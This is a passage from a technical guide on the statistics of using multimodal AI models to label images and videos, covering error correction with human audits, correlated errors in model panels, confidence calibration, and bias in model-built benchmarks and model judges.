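If researchers know a model's recall and false-alarm rate, they can work back from the reported share to the true one. Let p be the true share of positives, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. The model marks a share r of the positives and a share f of everything else, so the share it reports is

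$$q = r\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (r-f)\,p$$

Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

For model A, the correction gives (0.029 − 0.01) / (0.20 − 0.01) = 0.10, which is the true share. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this method in 1978 for medical screening tests. It corrects the overall estimate but doesn't show which labels are wrong.

The first equation also shows when a model reports too much or too little. The reported share is too high whenever the true share is below

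$$p^* = \frac{f}{1-r+f}$$

For model A, this threshold is about 1.2%. If 10% of videos are violations, the model flags 2.9%, which understates the problem. If only 0.5% are violations, it flags 1.1%, which overstates it.

For very rare violations, false alarms matter far more than misses. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a violation that makes up 0.1% of views. A model with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce an estimate of 0.19%, almost double the true figure. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false alarms, as long as recall stays acceptable.

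The correction fails in several situations:

- **Recall is close to the false-alarm rate.** The denominator is then close to zero. The two Gemma models that never reported music had a recall and a false-alarm rate of zero, so the formula gives 0/0.
- **The error rates come from different material.** Suppose model A's recall is 20% on a test set of fairly clear cases but 15% on the full collection. It would then report 2.4%, and the correction would give 7.4% instead of 10%. If its recall stayed at 20% but its false-alarm rate were 2% instead of 1%, the correction would give 14.7%.
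- **The error rates differ between groups.** TikTok's most elaborate version of its adapted model flagged 8.6% of acceptable videos overall in the test on sexually suggestive content, but 13.2% in the language group where it did worst. With equal recall and a true share of 10%, that difference alone would raise the group's reported share by about 4 points, and a single correction for all groups would leave it in place.
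- **The estimates of the error rates are too rough.** Dividing by r − f magnifies any uncertainty.

Dobi and colleagues give a formula for that uncertainty when independent samples supply the estimates of q, r and f:

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(\hat q) + \hat p^2\,\text{Var}(\hat r) + (1-\hat p)^2\,\text{Var}(\hat f)}{(\hat r-\hat f)^2}$$

With model A's error rates, the denominator is 0.036, so the correction multiplies the variance in the numerator by about 28. The factor would be only 1.3 for a model with 90% recall and the same false-alarm rate.

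Pinterest measures prevalence as a share of views, so a mistake on a popular item counts for more than one on an item that few people see. It therefore selects items for human checks with the same sampling method it uses for the main estimate. Error rates measured on test items chosen for convenience could be wrong for this purpose if models make more mistakes on popular content.

### When the labels go into a regression

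Researchers often want to know how a label relates to another variable, such as whether stories about conflict attract more views. Pipal and colleagues regressed the logarithm of views for 599 TikTok news videos on human codes for each video, adjusting for outlet. They then repeated the regression with the models' codes.

With human codes, conflict stories had about 2.2 times as many views as otherwise similar videos (a coefficient of 0.79). With the models' codes, the coefficient averaged a fifth of that, equivalent to about 17% more views. The coefficient for negative news shrank by about half. Both coefficients were too small in all 18 combinations of model and input tested.

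Errors shrink such differences even when they have nothing to do with views, because each group then contains some videos that belong in the other. If d is the true difference in average views between positive and negative videos, a simple comparison of flagged and unflagged videos will on average show

$$d_{\text{observed}} = d \times (\text{precision} - m)$$

where m is the share of unflagged videos that are really positive. For model A, precision is 69% and m is 8%, so a true difference of 1,000 views would look like a difference of about 610.

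This effect probably explains only part of the result for conflict. When two annotators mark similar shares of videos, the factor in brackets is close to their chance-corrected agreement. With frames and sound as input, the models' alpha with the human codes for conflict was between 0.48 and 0.67, so unrelated errors would leave about half to two-thirds of the coefficient rather than a fifth. The models may have made more mistakes on widely watched videos. Errors in other codes, such as negative news, could also have distorted the result, because the regression estimates all the coefficients together.

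Macro-F1 was little help in choosing the input for the regression. Among three kinds of input, the one with the highest macro-F1 gave the coefficient closest to the human-coded one in 17 of 42 cases, compared with an expected 14 if the input were picked at random. Macro-F1 depends on how many errors of each kind a model makes but not on which videos they affect. With 599 videos, the human-coded coefficients are uncertain by about 0.6 in either direction, so another sample might favour different inputs. Still, a good F1 is not enough to justify using a model's labels in a regression.

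### Adding a small human audit

The most dependable remedy is to have people label a random sample of the same collection and combine their labels with the model's. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this for averages and other statistics. For a share, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in A}\,(y_j-\hat y_j)$$

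Here N is the number of videos in the collection, A is a random sample of n videos that people have audited, ŷ is the model's label and y is the human label. The first term is the share of the whole collection that the model labels positive. The second is the average difference between the model's labels and the human labels in the audit.

Suppose model A labels 100,000 videos and flags 2.9% of them as violations. In a random audit of 1,000 of these videos, people would on average find 80 violations the model missed and 9 false alarms. The adjustment is (80 − 9) / 1,000, or 7.1 points, which brings the estimate to 10%.

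The method makes no assumption about the kind of errors the model makes, but it does require a random audit and correct human labels. Its variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(\hat y)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(y-\hat y)}{n}$$

The second term usually dominates, because n is much smaller than N. A more accurate model makes that term smaller. The next table shows the 95% confidence intervals for a true share of 10%, assuming the audit of 1,000 videos turns out exactly as expected.

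| Method | Recall 20%, false-alarm rate 1% | Recall 90%, false-alarm rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Human audit alone | 8.1% to 11.9% | 8.1% to 11.9% |
| Correction with recall and false-alarm rate from the audit | 4.8% to 15.2% | 9.0% to 11.0% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8.2% to 11.8% | 9.1% to 10.9% |

Combining the low-recall model's labels with the human labels adds only as much information as about 70 more human labels would. With a model whose recall is 90%, the same audit is as informative as about 4,500 human labels alone.

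Correcting the estimate with the recall and false-alarm rate works poorly for the low-recall model because the audit contains only about 100 violations from which to estimate recall. The correction is more useful when the error rates come from a separate test set with many violations, provided those rates also hold for the collection.

### Audits for regressions and rare classes

Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to regressions, and to audits in which some items have a higher chance of selection than others. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed it for text, but the mathematics also applies to images and video. The method has four steps:

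1. Give every item a known chance π of a human audit, and draw the audit sample accordingly.
2. Use the audited items to train a small statistical model that predicts the human label from the multimodal model's label and other known facts, such as the outlet. To avoid overfitting, split the data into several parts and make the predictions for each part with a model trained on the others.
3. Replace each label with a corrected value.
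4. Run the regression on the corrected values.

The corrected value for item i is

$$\tilde y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i-\hat g_i)$$

where ĝ is the prediction from step 2, and R is 1 if people audited the item and 0 if they didn't. An unaudited item keeps its prediction. If π is 1% and the prediction is 0 for an audited item that people marked as positive, the corrected value is 0 + 100 × (1 − 0) = 100. Such values make no sense as labels for single videos, but each audited item stands in for 100 items like it, and the errors cancel out on average. If every item has the same π and ĝ is just the multimodal model's label, the average of the corrected values is exactly the prediction-powered estimate.

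Egami and colleagues tested the method by estimating shares in several text collections of about 500 items each, using 100 human labels and an older open-weight language model. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of each estimate in percentage points.

| Text task | Model's accuracy | Model labels only | 100 human labels only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
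| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

On emotion, the uncorrected labels came slightly closer to the truth than the combined estimate did, but their confidence intervals were too narrow. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. The uncorrected intervals did so only 67% of the time on emotion and less than 1% on the other two tasks, while the combined intervals did so 94% to 96% of the time on all three. In a simulated regression, even with labels that were 90% accurate, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

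These guarantees hold only if every item has a known, non-zero chance of being audited. The common practice of checking only the videos that a model has flagged doesn't meet this condition, and it can't reveal missed positives, only false alarms. The whole collection must also be available from the start, so an audit of last year's videos can't correct this year's labels. Finally, the human labels must be right, since the method corrects towards them.

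Egami and colleagues describe the method for regressions in which the label is the outcome, such as whether some outlets publish more conflict stories than others. In the regression on TikTok views, the labels are explanatory variables, so it would need a different version of the method. A regression on the audited videos alone would also avoid the models' errors, but with a much smaller sample.

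Rare classes require larger or better-targeted audits. If 1% of videos are violations, a random audit of 100 videos has a 37% chance of containing none. An audit can instead favour videos that are more likely to be violations, as long as researchers record each video's chance of selection and weight each video by the inverse of that chance in the estimate.

Pinterest selects items for its daily estimate with a probability roughly proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score from the company's safety systems. This made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the samples as in those selected by views alone.

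Relying too heavily on the risk score can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues with 10,000 labels, using the score to select the sample narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. When they raised the score to the fourth power, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A violation with a low score then had almost no chance of selection, and when one was selected, its very large weight dominated the estimate.

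## Errors that models share, and what votes and confidence scores can detect

Human audits cost money, so many projects look for cheaper ways to catch errors. They can have several models label each item and keep the majority label, or have one model give a confidence score with each label and send only the low-scoring items to people.

The case for voting goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose five models each give the right yes-or-no label 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right 94% of the time, or 99.7% with 17 such models. But most of the 17 can wrongly label a chair with a missing leg as having four legs, because they all associate chairs with four legs. The benefit of voting depends on how often models share errors like this.

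### How many voters a panel is worth

When errors are correlated, a panel of n models is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

Here r is the average correlation between two models' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail on the same items. With 17 models and r = 0.3, the effective number is 17 / (1 + 16 × 0.3), or about three. Adding more models would barely help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 3.3 here.

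The formula comes from the variance of the share of models that are right. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives that variance for models that are each right with probability p:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big(1+(n-1)\,r\big)$$

If the models were independent, the last factor would be 1, so correlation has the same effect as dividing n by that factor. The formula doesn't show whether the majority is right. If most models misread a certain kind of item, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

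Measured correlations between models' errors are often above 0.3. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product labels in online shops. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel still beat every individual judge. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt. On a text task, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

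### Seventeen models from eight families

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) reports the most detailed test on images. It covers 17 models from eight families, such as Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL, on three sets of questions about images. VQAv2 has general questions, TextVQA has questions that require reading text in the picture, and GQA has questions about objects and how they relate. Three of the models had extra training for such questions, so not all were off-the-shelf.

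| | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation within families | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Error correlation between families | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Effective voters, by Bugaud's measure | 2.9 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 86.3% | 82.9% | 64.3% |
| Accuracy of a weighted vote of all 17 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 64.0% |
| Accuracy when families vote first | 86.6% | 85.3% | 64.2% |
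| Questions where the best model is right and the majority wrong | 2.5% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

Bugaud's measure uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which is equivalent to putting the squared correlations into the formula above. Squaring makes the correlations smaller, so the number of voters comes out higher. With unsquared correlations, the formula gives only 1.6 to 2.0 voters.

Voting raised the score by 3 points on TextVQA and very slightly on VQAv2, but lowered it slightly on GQA. On VQAv2, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it, which lowered the score by about 2.0 points. On another 7.1%, the best model was wrong but some other model was right, and voting recovered about 2.2 points there.

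Five of the 17 models belong to the Qwen2.5-VL family, so a mistake they all make gets five votes. Bugaud therefore reduced each family's answers to one, then took a vote across the eight families, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. This corrected the answers to 18% to 26% of the questions on which the majority had outvoted the best model. But on VQAv2 it corrected 375 wrong answers and made 404 right answers wrong. It did the most harm on TextVQA, because the Qwen2.5-VL models are good at reading text and lost influence to weaker families.

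A milder correction, which gives less weight to models from large families and accounts for each family's quality, gained 0.2 to 0.3 points on all three sets. A small classifier trained to choose among the panel's answers gained 0.6 to 2.5 points. All these methods need labelled examples to set their weights. A simpler option is to avoid near-duplicates by keeping only the best model from each family. This smaller panel came within 0.1 points of all 17 models on VQAv2 and matched them on GQA, but lost 0.7 points on TextVQA.

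At least one of the 17 models was right on about 95% of the VQAv2 questions, but voting doesn't identify which one. For the same reason, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In a text-only test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy for a majority vote of 15 models and 90.5% for the best one. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

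### Why consensus worked on eye charts

An eye-chart study from July 2026 seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) tested the consumer versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, each in a fast mode and a slower "thinking" mode, for a total of eight settings. The main charts show the letter E turned left, right, up or down, and the models had to report the direction of each of 61 letters.

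Accuracy ranged from 43.0% for Gemini in fast mode to 97.0% for GPT in fast mode. The researchers also measured how often each setting matched the most common answer across the whole pool, which requires no answer key. This agreement rate was nearly the same as accuracy. Gemini's fast mode, for example, agreed with the consensus on 44.2% of letters. Across the eight settings, agreement and accuracy had a correlation of 0.998.

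This is compatible with Bugaud's results. Bugaud's correlations measure whether two models fail on the same questions, while the 0.998 correlation measures whether a setting's overall agreement with the consensus predicts its overall accuracy. It must do so if the consensus is nearly always right.

The consensus was usually right on these charts because the models made different mistakes. When every E pointed up, Claude's fast mode mostly answered "down". Gemini was also nearly always wrong on this chart, but its errors across the charts leaned towards "right". GPT, and Grok in thinking mode, read the all-up chart almost perfectly, and the correct answer could win because the wrong votes were split. A panel of only Claude and Gemini would have got most of that chart wrong. With yes-or-no labels, all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

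Eight settings from four models are also a small basis for such a high correlation. Each setting helped form the consensus it was scored against, and Wasif and colleagues acknowledge that excluding it from the consensus would weaken the match slightly. The accuracies range from 43% to 97%, which makes them easy to rank, so the result is little help in choosing between models that score 90% and 93%. Consensus looks useful for spotting a very weak model, provided people have checked a sample and found that the majority is usually right. It doesn't identify which of a good model's labels are wrong.

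### Measuring a model's confidence

Stated confidence is a percentage that the model is prompted to give with its label. Token probability is the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. It requires no extra computation, but some commercial services don't reveal it, and *Just how sure are you?* (2026) notes that it becomes less reliable after models are trained on human preferences. Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and counting how often it gives the same answer. These signals can disagree, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can have good token probabilities but poor stated confidence, or the reverse.

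A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts labels into M bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{mean confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

B<sub>m</sub> is the set of labels in bin m, and n is the total number of labels. If a model is 95% confident in every label and 75% of them are right, its ECE is 0.20.

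*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the confidence that models stated when answering questions about images and videos. The image questions discussed here come from a hard test covering many academic subjects, and the video questions test perception.

| Model | Image accuracy | Image ECE | Video accuracy | Video ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 74.6% | 0.073 |
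| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 74.9% | 0.225 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 80.0% | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.7% | 0.496 | 66.9% | 0.235 |

Most of the models were overconfident. GPT-4.1 answered 65% of the image questions correctly, with an average confidence of about 97%, assuming it was overconfident throughout. On the videos, o3 and GPT-4.1 were equally accurate, but o3's expected calibration error (ECE) was only a third as large. Good calibration is therefore possible, but accuracy doesn't guarantee it. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and results may differ on simple labelling questions.

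A filter needs wrong labels to receive lower scores than right ones, and even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that is 75% confident in every label and right on 75% of them has an ECE of zero, but its scores can't show which labels to review. The standard measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for a useless score.

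Some signals work fairly well by that measure. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested three small open-weight models on charts that a program drew from known data. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.88. They also redrew each chart in eight styles without changing the data and measured how often the model gave the same answer, which had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91. Taking the most common answer (or the median, for numbers) across the eight drawings raised accuracy by about 6 points, while a majority vote over eight runs on the same drawing changed it by about 1 point or less.

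Confidence ratings were less useful on a real scientific collection. *Do Vision-Language Models See Dwarf Galaxies the Way We Do?* (Tanoglidis, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to sort 43,677 candidates from a sky survey into dwarf galaxies and junk. Volunteers had already voted on each candidate, and where they largely agreed, the model's precision was 95% and its recall 89%. But the model gave a "high" confidence rating to only 135 of the 12,599 candidates it labelled as dwarf galaxies, too few to guide much follow-up work.

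The researchers then ran the model ten times on each of 4,000 candidates. Candidates that the model labelled "dwarf" more often had more votes from volunteers on average, but those with the same model score ranged from very few votes to very many. The score therefore can't replace the volunteers' votes, though it may still track the truth, since the volunteers could be wrong about some candidates.

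### Sending uncertain items to people

When uncertain items go to people, as in TikTok's system, the hard part is choosing the cut-off. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, propose a method that works backwards from the error rate a project can accept, for example 5% of the finished dataset:

1. The model labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score.
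2. Experts label a random sample.
3. For each possible cut-off, the researcher uses the sample to calculate an upper limit on the share of the whole collection that is both below the cut-off and wrong.
4. The researcher raises the cut-off as far as possible while this limit stays within 5%. Experts then label everything above it.

If the limits are calculated at the 95% level and the experts are right, there is at least a 95% probability that the finished dataset has at most 5% errors. This holds even if the uncertainty scores are poor, but the experts then have more work to do. On ImageNet, experts could skip 60% of the images when the scores came from a conventional classifier trained on ImageNet. On three text tasks that used GPT-4o's stated confidence, they could skip only 14% to 28% of the items.

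A fixed cut-off is simpler, but the resulting error rate is unpredictable. When Candès and colleagues sent experts every text with an uncertainty of at least 10%, the final error rate was 3.0% on one task and 10.1% on another. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found that confident labels were not accurate enough to keep without checking, although confidence helped to rank items on most tasks.

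The 5% limit applies to the whole collection, so if a rare class matters to a project, that class needs its own limit.

### Errors that pass every filter

Voting detects disagreement between models, repeated sampling detects disagreement between runs, and a confidence threshold detects low scores. A wrong label passes all three checks if every model gives it on every run with high confidence. *Human-Corrected Labels Learning* (2025) has people correct only images whose model labels conflict. It gives the example of a gramophone that a model labels as a crocodile's head with its highest confidence. If the other models made the same mistake, nobody would review that image.

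*Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (Khanbayov and Kurban, August 2026) measured how many stable errors different checks can find. Qwen2.5-VL 7B answered 900 questions about charts, each redrawn in eight styles. It made stable errors on 97 of them, giving the same wrong answer in at least three-quarters of the styles. The researchers adjusted every tunable check so that it wrongly flagged 14% of the correct answers. Flagging answers at random at that rate would also catch 14% of the stable errors.

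| Check | Stable errors flagged |
|---|---|
| Token probability | 25.8% |
| Repeated sampling | 23.1% |
| Redrawing in other styles | 0% |
| Changing the data | 53.6% |

Redrawing scored zero because of how the researchers selected the errors, and the result for repeated sampling is based on only 39 errors. Still, token probability and repeated sampling did only modestly better than chance, because the model was consistent and confident in most of these mistakes.

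The most successful check changes the chart's data so that the answer should change by a known amount. Suppose a model reads every bar 10 units too high, so it reads 40 as 50. If the researcher doubles the bar to 80, the model reads 90, but twice its first answer would be 100. The mismatch reveals the error without an answer key. A model that reads every bar 50% too high would pass this test, since it reads 60 and then 120. Adding 20 to the original bar would catch this error, because the model would read 90 instead of 80, its first answer plus 20. Even with several such edits, 28 of the 97 errors produced no mismatch.

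Photographs rarely come with data to edit, but some labels allow a similar test. Mirroring a photograph should change the correct label from "damage on the left" to "damage on the right", so the test would expose a model that always answers "left". A model that consistently confuses left with right would still pass, because its wrong answer flips too.

Khanbayov and Kurban's earlier paper also shows why agreement is especially weak evidence for yes-or-no labels. If a model's wrong answers are always spread evenly over at least three alternatives, no wrong answer can get more than a third of the votes, so any answer that does must be right. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, which can get every vote, so even unanimous agreement doesn't prove that a label is right. Gemini's fast mode came close to this kind of misleading agreement on the eye charts, even with four possible answers.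 On charts where all the letters matched, it gave every letter the same direction in 96% of trials, but its overall accuracy was 43%.

Panels of models also make confident errors. In *Vision-Language Model Ensembles Achieve Human-Expert Accuracy for Galaxy Merger Classification*, Chiaberge, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) combined 15 settings of four small models to decide whether simulated galaxies were merging. A simple majority vote was right on 27 of 41 images. Weighting each vote by its setting's error rates raised this to 34, though the researchers had measured those rates largely on the same images. The weighted panel gave 30 labels with at least 80% confidence, and five of them were wrong. It gave three of the merging systems a merger probability below 3%.

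The weighting multiplies the evidence from all 15 settings as if their errors were independent, which probably makes the panel's confidence scores too high. Human panels have the same weakness. When 14 people labelled the same images and other researchers combined their votes in a similar way, six of the labels with high confidence were wrong.

People therefore need to check some of the items that pass the filters, as well as those that fail. If 3% of the confident, unanimous labels are wrong, checking 100 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

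## Model labels in benchmarks

A wrong label that passes every filter does extra harm in a benchmark, because researchers use the labels to judge other systems. A system that gives the right answer to such an item loses a point for it. People who build benchmarks use multimodal models in three ways, each with its own weakness:

- The model writes the answer key. Its errors then count as correct answers, and the wording of its questions may contain clues that the same model can pick up.
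- The model proposes labels and people check them. Reviewers may accept a wrong suggestion that they would not have come up with themselves.
- The model scores the outputs of other systems, for example by judging whether a generated image shows "three red apples". It may prefer outputs from its own family, or misjudge systems that are much newer than it is.

### How an answer key becomes circular

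The case against letting a model write the key unchecked runs as follows:

1. Model A writes the key and gets some items wrong.
2. The benchmark counts an answer as correct if it matches the key.
3. Some of the tested systems share A's errors more than others do.
4. Therefore those systems score too high, and a system that avoids A's errors scores too low.

The first two premises apply to any imperfect answer key, including one made by humans. The third is plausible because the tests of voting panels showed that models from the same family share more mistakes than unrelated models do.

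The size of the effect depends on how often each system repeats the key's errors. Let e be the share of items that the key gets wrong, a the share of the other items that a system answers correctly, and s the share of the key's errors that the system repeats. Then

$$\text{score} = (1-e)\,a + e\,s$$

The table shows four invented systems and a key that is wrong on 10% of items.

| System | Correct where the key is right | Correct where the key is wrong | Repeats the key's error | True accuracy | Score |
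|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Copy of the key | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Relative of model A | 95% | 20% | 60% | 87.5% | 91.5% |
| Unrelated system | 97% | 60% | 20% | 93.3% | 89.3% |

A perfect system can't score above 90%, while one that copies the answer key scores 100%. The last two rows show a more realistic case, in which the system related to model A is almost 6 points less accurate than the unrelated system but scores 2 points higher.

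If a fraction e of the answer key's labels are wrong, the measured gap between two systems can be off by at most 2e. This happens when one system repeats every error in the key and the other gives the correct answer each time. The common argument that keys contain too few errors to change a ranking therefore holds when e is small compared with the gap. A key with 1% errors can't reverse the order of two systems that are 5 points apart, but it could reverse two that are 1 point apart, and leading systems are often that close.

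Mohammad and Younis offer some evidence for the reply, although it concerns human labels. After they removed items with doubtful labels, the error rate of InternVL3-14B on their OpenImages questions fell from 31.2% to 21.4%, and that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 18.4% to 9.1%. The gap between the two models hardly changed. However, they looked for wrong labels mainly among items where at least 27 of 30 models contradicted the label. Such labels raised nearly every model's error rate by about the same amount, so removing them could hardly change a ranking. Wrong labels that affect only some models' scores can change it. When Neuhaus and Hein corrected the labels of POPE, the leading model fell to tenth place.

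### Do models do better on their own questions?

The most direct sign that a model has an advantage on questions it generated comes from *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which tested models on multiple-choice questions about driving scenes without the images. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had generated the questions, scored 38.1%, compared with 32.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 29.6% for Qwen2-VL 7B. The paper suggests that the wrong options contain wording patterns typical of the model that wrote them.

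Gemini 2.5 Pro is also the strongest of the three, so it may be better at guessing from text. The test measures clues in the wording, not errors the model shares with the answer key, although both would favour the model that wrote the benchmark.

*Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) found no such advantage. Qwen, GPT and Gemini models wrote its questions, and one tested model did not do significantly better on its own questions than on the others. The check was small and could have missed a modest advantage. The model's own questions might also have been harder than the rest, which would hide any advantage. A better test would compare the model's lead over other systems on its own questions with its lead on the other questions. Models also gained little from pictures made by their own family. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the usual number of legs, rather than the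 number shown, for every altered animal that a Gemini model had drawn.

Benchmark builders can prevent much of the problem by taking the answers from a source other than the model that writes the questions. *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark of videos filmed from the wearer's point of view, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write its questions and also tested that model. Gemini only filled in fixed templates, while the correct answers and the wrong options came from existing annotations under set rules. Four models, including Gemini, then tried the questions without the video, and the builders dropped any question that Gemini and at least one other model answered correctly. This removes many of the clues in the wording, but errors in the original annotations remain.

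### What reviewers change and what they miss

Another safeguard is to give the labelling model an easier version of the task. *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) used this approach in a benchmark for reading blurred text. Volunteers recruited online filmed an object with text on it while walking backwards for about eight seconds, so the text shrank until it was hard to read. GPT-5 transcribed the sharp first frame, and this transcription was used to label the later frames. Other volunteers took pairs of photographs, one close up and one from further away. Because GPT-5 worked from the clear version, its mistakes are less likely to match those of a system that has to read the blurred one.

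GPT-5's labels were unreliable even on the easier task. Tang and Shin checked the labels of all 280 videos and 277 photographs they held out for validation and testing, and changed 20% of the video labels and 56% of the photo labels.

A label counts as changed even if only one line was missing, so these figures are not word error rates. Most changes to photo labels were needed because GPT-5's transcription was incomplete. Such omissions still distort scores. Suppose an image shows 75 words, about the average for this benchmark, and the label contains only 60 of them. A system that reads all 75 gets a precision of 80% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.89, while one that leaves out the same 15 words gets an F1 of 1.00.

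The share of labels that reviewers change also doesn't show how many errors they miss. If they change 20% of the labels but catch only 80% of the faulty ones, then 25% were originally faulty and 5% still are. At the same catch rate, 14% of the photograph labels would still be faulty. Tang and Shin's figures show that the unchecked labels would have made a poor answer key, but they don't show how accurate the corrected key is.

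Reviewers can miss errors through carelessness or through anchoring, where seeing a suggested label pulls their judgement towards it. Anchoring is worse for a benchmark because the surviving errors are the model's own, which raises the scores of systems that make the same errors. A careless person labelling from scratch also makes mistakes, but has no particular reason to make the same ones as GPT-5.

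Reviewed datasets rarely make it possible to tell whether annotators anchored on a model's suggestions or made honest corrections. The relabelled ImageNet photographs and E-Waste-Bench both have this problem, because their annotators saw model suggestions.

To measure anchoring, a researcher can have one group review the model's suggestions while a similar group labels the same items without them. Suppose the first group accepts 30% of the wrong suggestions, and the second group gives the same wrong label for 10% of those items. Anchoring then accounts for the 20-point difference. If the model is wrong on 10% of all items, the reviewed answer key would contain the model's wrong label for 3% of items, compared with 1% if people had labeled them without suggestions.

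A cheaper check is to plant known errors among the suggestions and count how many the reviewers accept. The planted errors should be mistakes that a model made on items with trusted labels, since random ones would be too easy to spot. Projects can also avoid the problem by hiding the suggestion until the person has answered. For example, when a person checked some of the labels that Claude Opus 5.5 had judged for Mohammad and Younis, that person saw only the image and the question.

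### Models that favour their own family

When a model scores free-form outputs, such as captions or generated images, its preferences can affect the result even without a fixed answer key. A model may give its own captions the highest marks because it is biased or because they are the best. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of text, therefore recommends having different judges evaluate the same outputs and checking whether a judge from the same model family favors them more than the others do.

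Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, applied a similar idea to image captions. Twelve models each wrote captions for 4,500 photographs and then scored everyone's captions, once with human captions for comparison and once without. That produced about 1.3 million scores. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated

$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \text{score}_j(\text{caption}_{ik})$$

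which is the average score that judge j gave to the captions of model i over N photographs. They first rescaled each judge's scores to the same mean and spread, so that a generous judge doesn't look biased. They then did the same for the scores that each caption writer received, so that good captions don't look like favouritism. A positive value for a model judging itself means that it rates its own captions higher than the other judges do, after these adjustments.

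All 12 models had positive values. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest, at 3.02, and Gemma 3 4B had 1.37. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured captions from other LLaVA models. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unusually high score to its own caption, which described something that wasn't in the picture.

These values show that the preference is widespread, but not how large it is in points. If the other judges nearly agree about a model's captions, even a small difference in raw scores produces a high value. With 12 judges, the largest possible value is a little over 3, so InternVL2.5-8B is close to the maximum. Its raw scores could still differ from the other judges' by a large or small amount.

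*Play Favorites* (2025) measured self-preference in models judging text. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs, while Llama 3 8B rated its own lower than they deserved. The favouritism was about as large as a score difference of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A bias of this size could change which model ranks higher only when their scores are close.

The image benchmark *MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests systems that combine several reference pictures into a new one. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each task and then answered them for each output. The researchers repeated the scoring with GPT-5.4 as the judge and kept everything else the same.

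| Image generator | Developer | Scored by Gemini 3 Pro | Scored by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | OpenAI | 88.8 | 86.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 85.1 | 81.2 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | 81.2 | 78.4 |
| Seedream 5.0 | ByteDance | 78.8 | 74.7 |
| Seedream 4.0 | ByteDance | 77.8 | 75.5 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | OpenAI | 77.5 | 75.2 |

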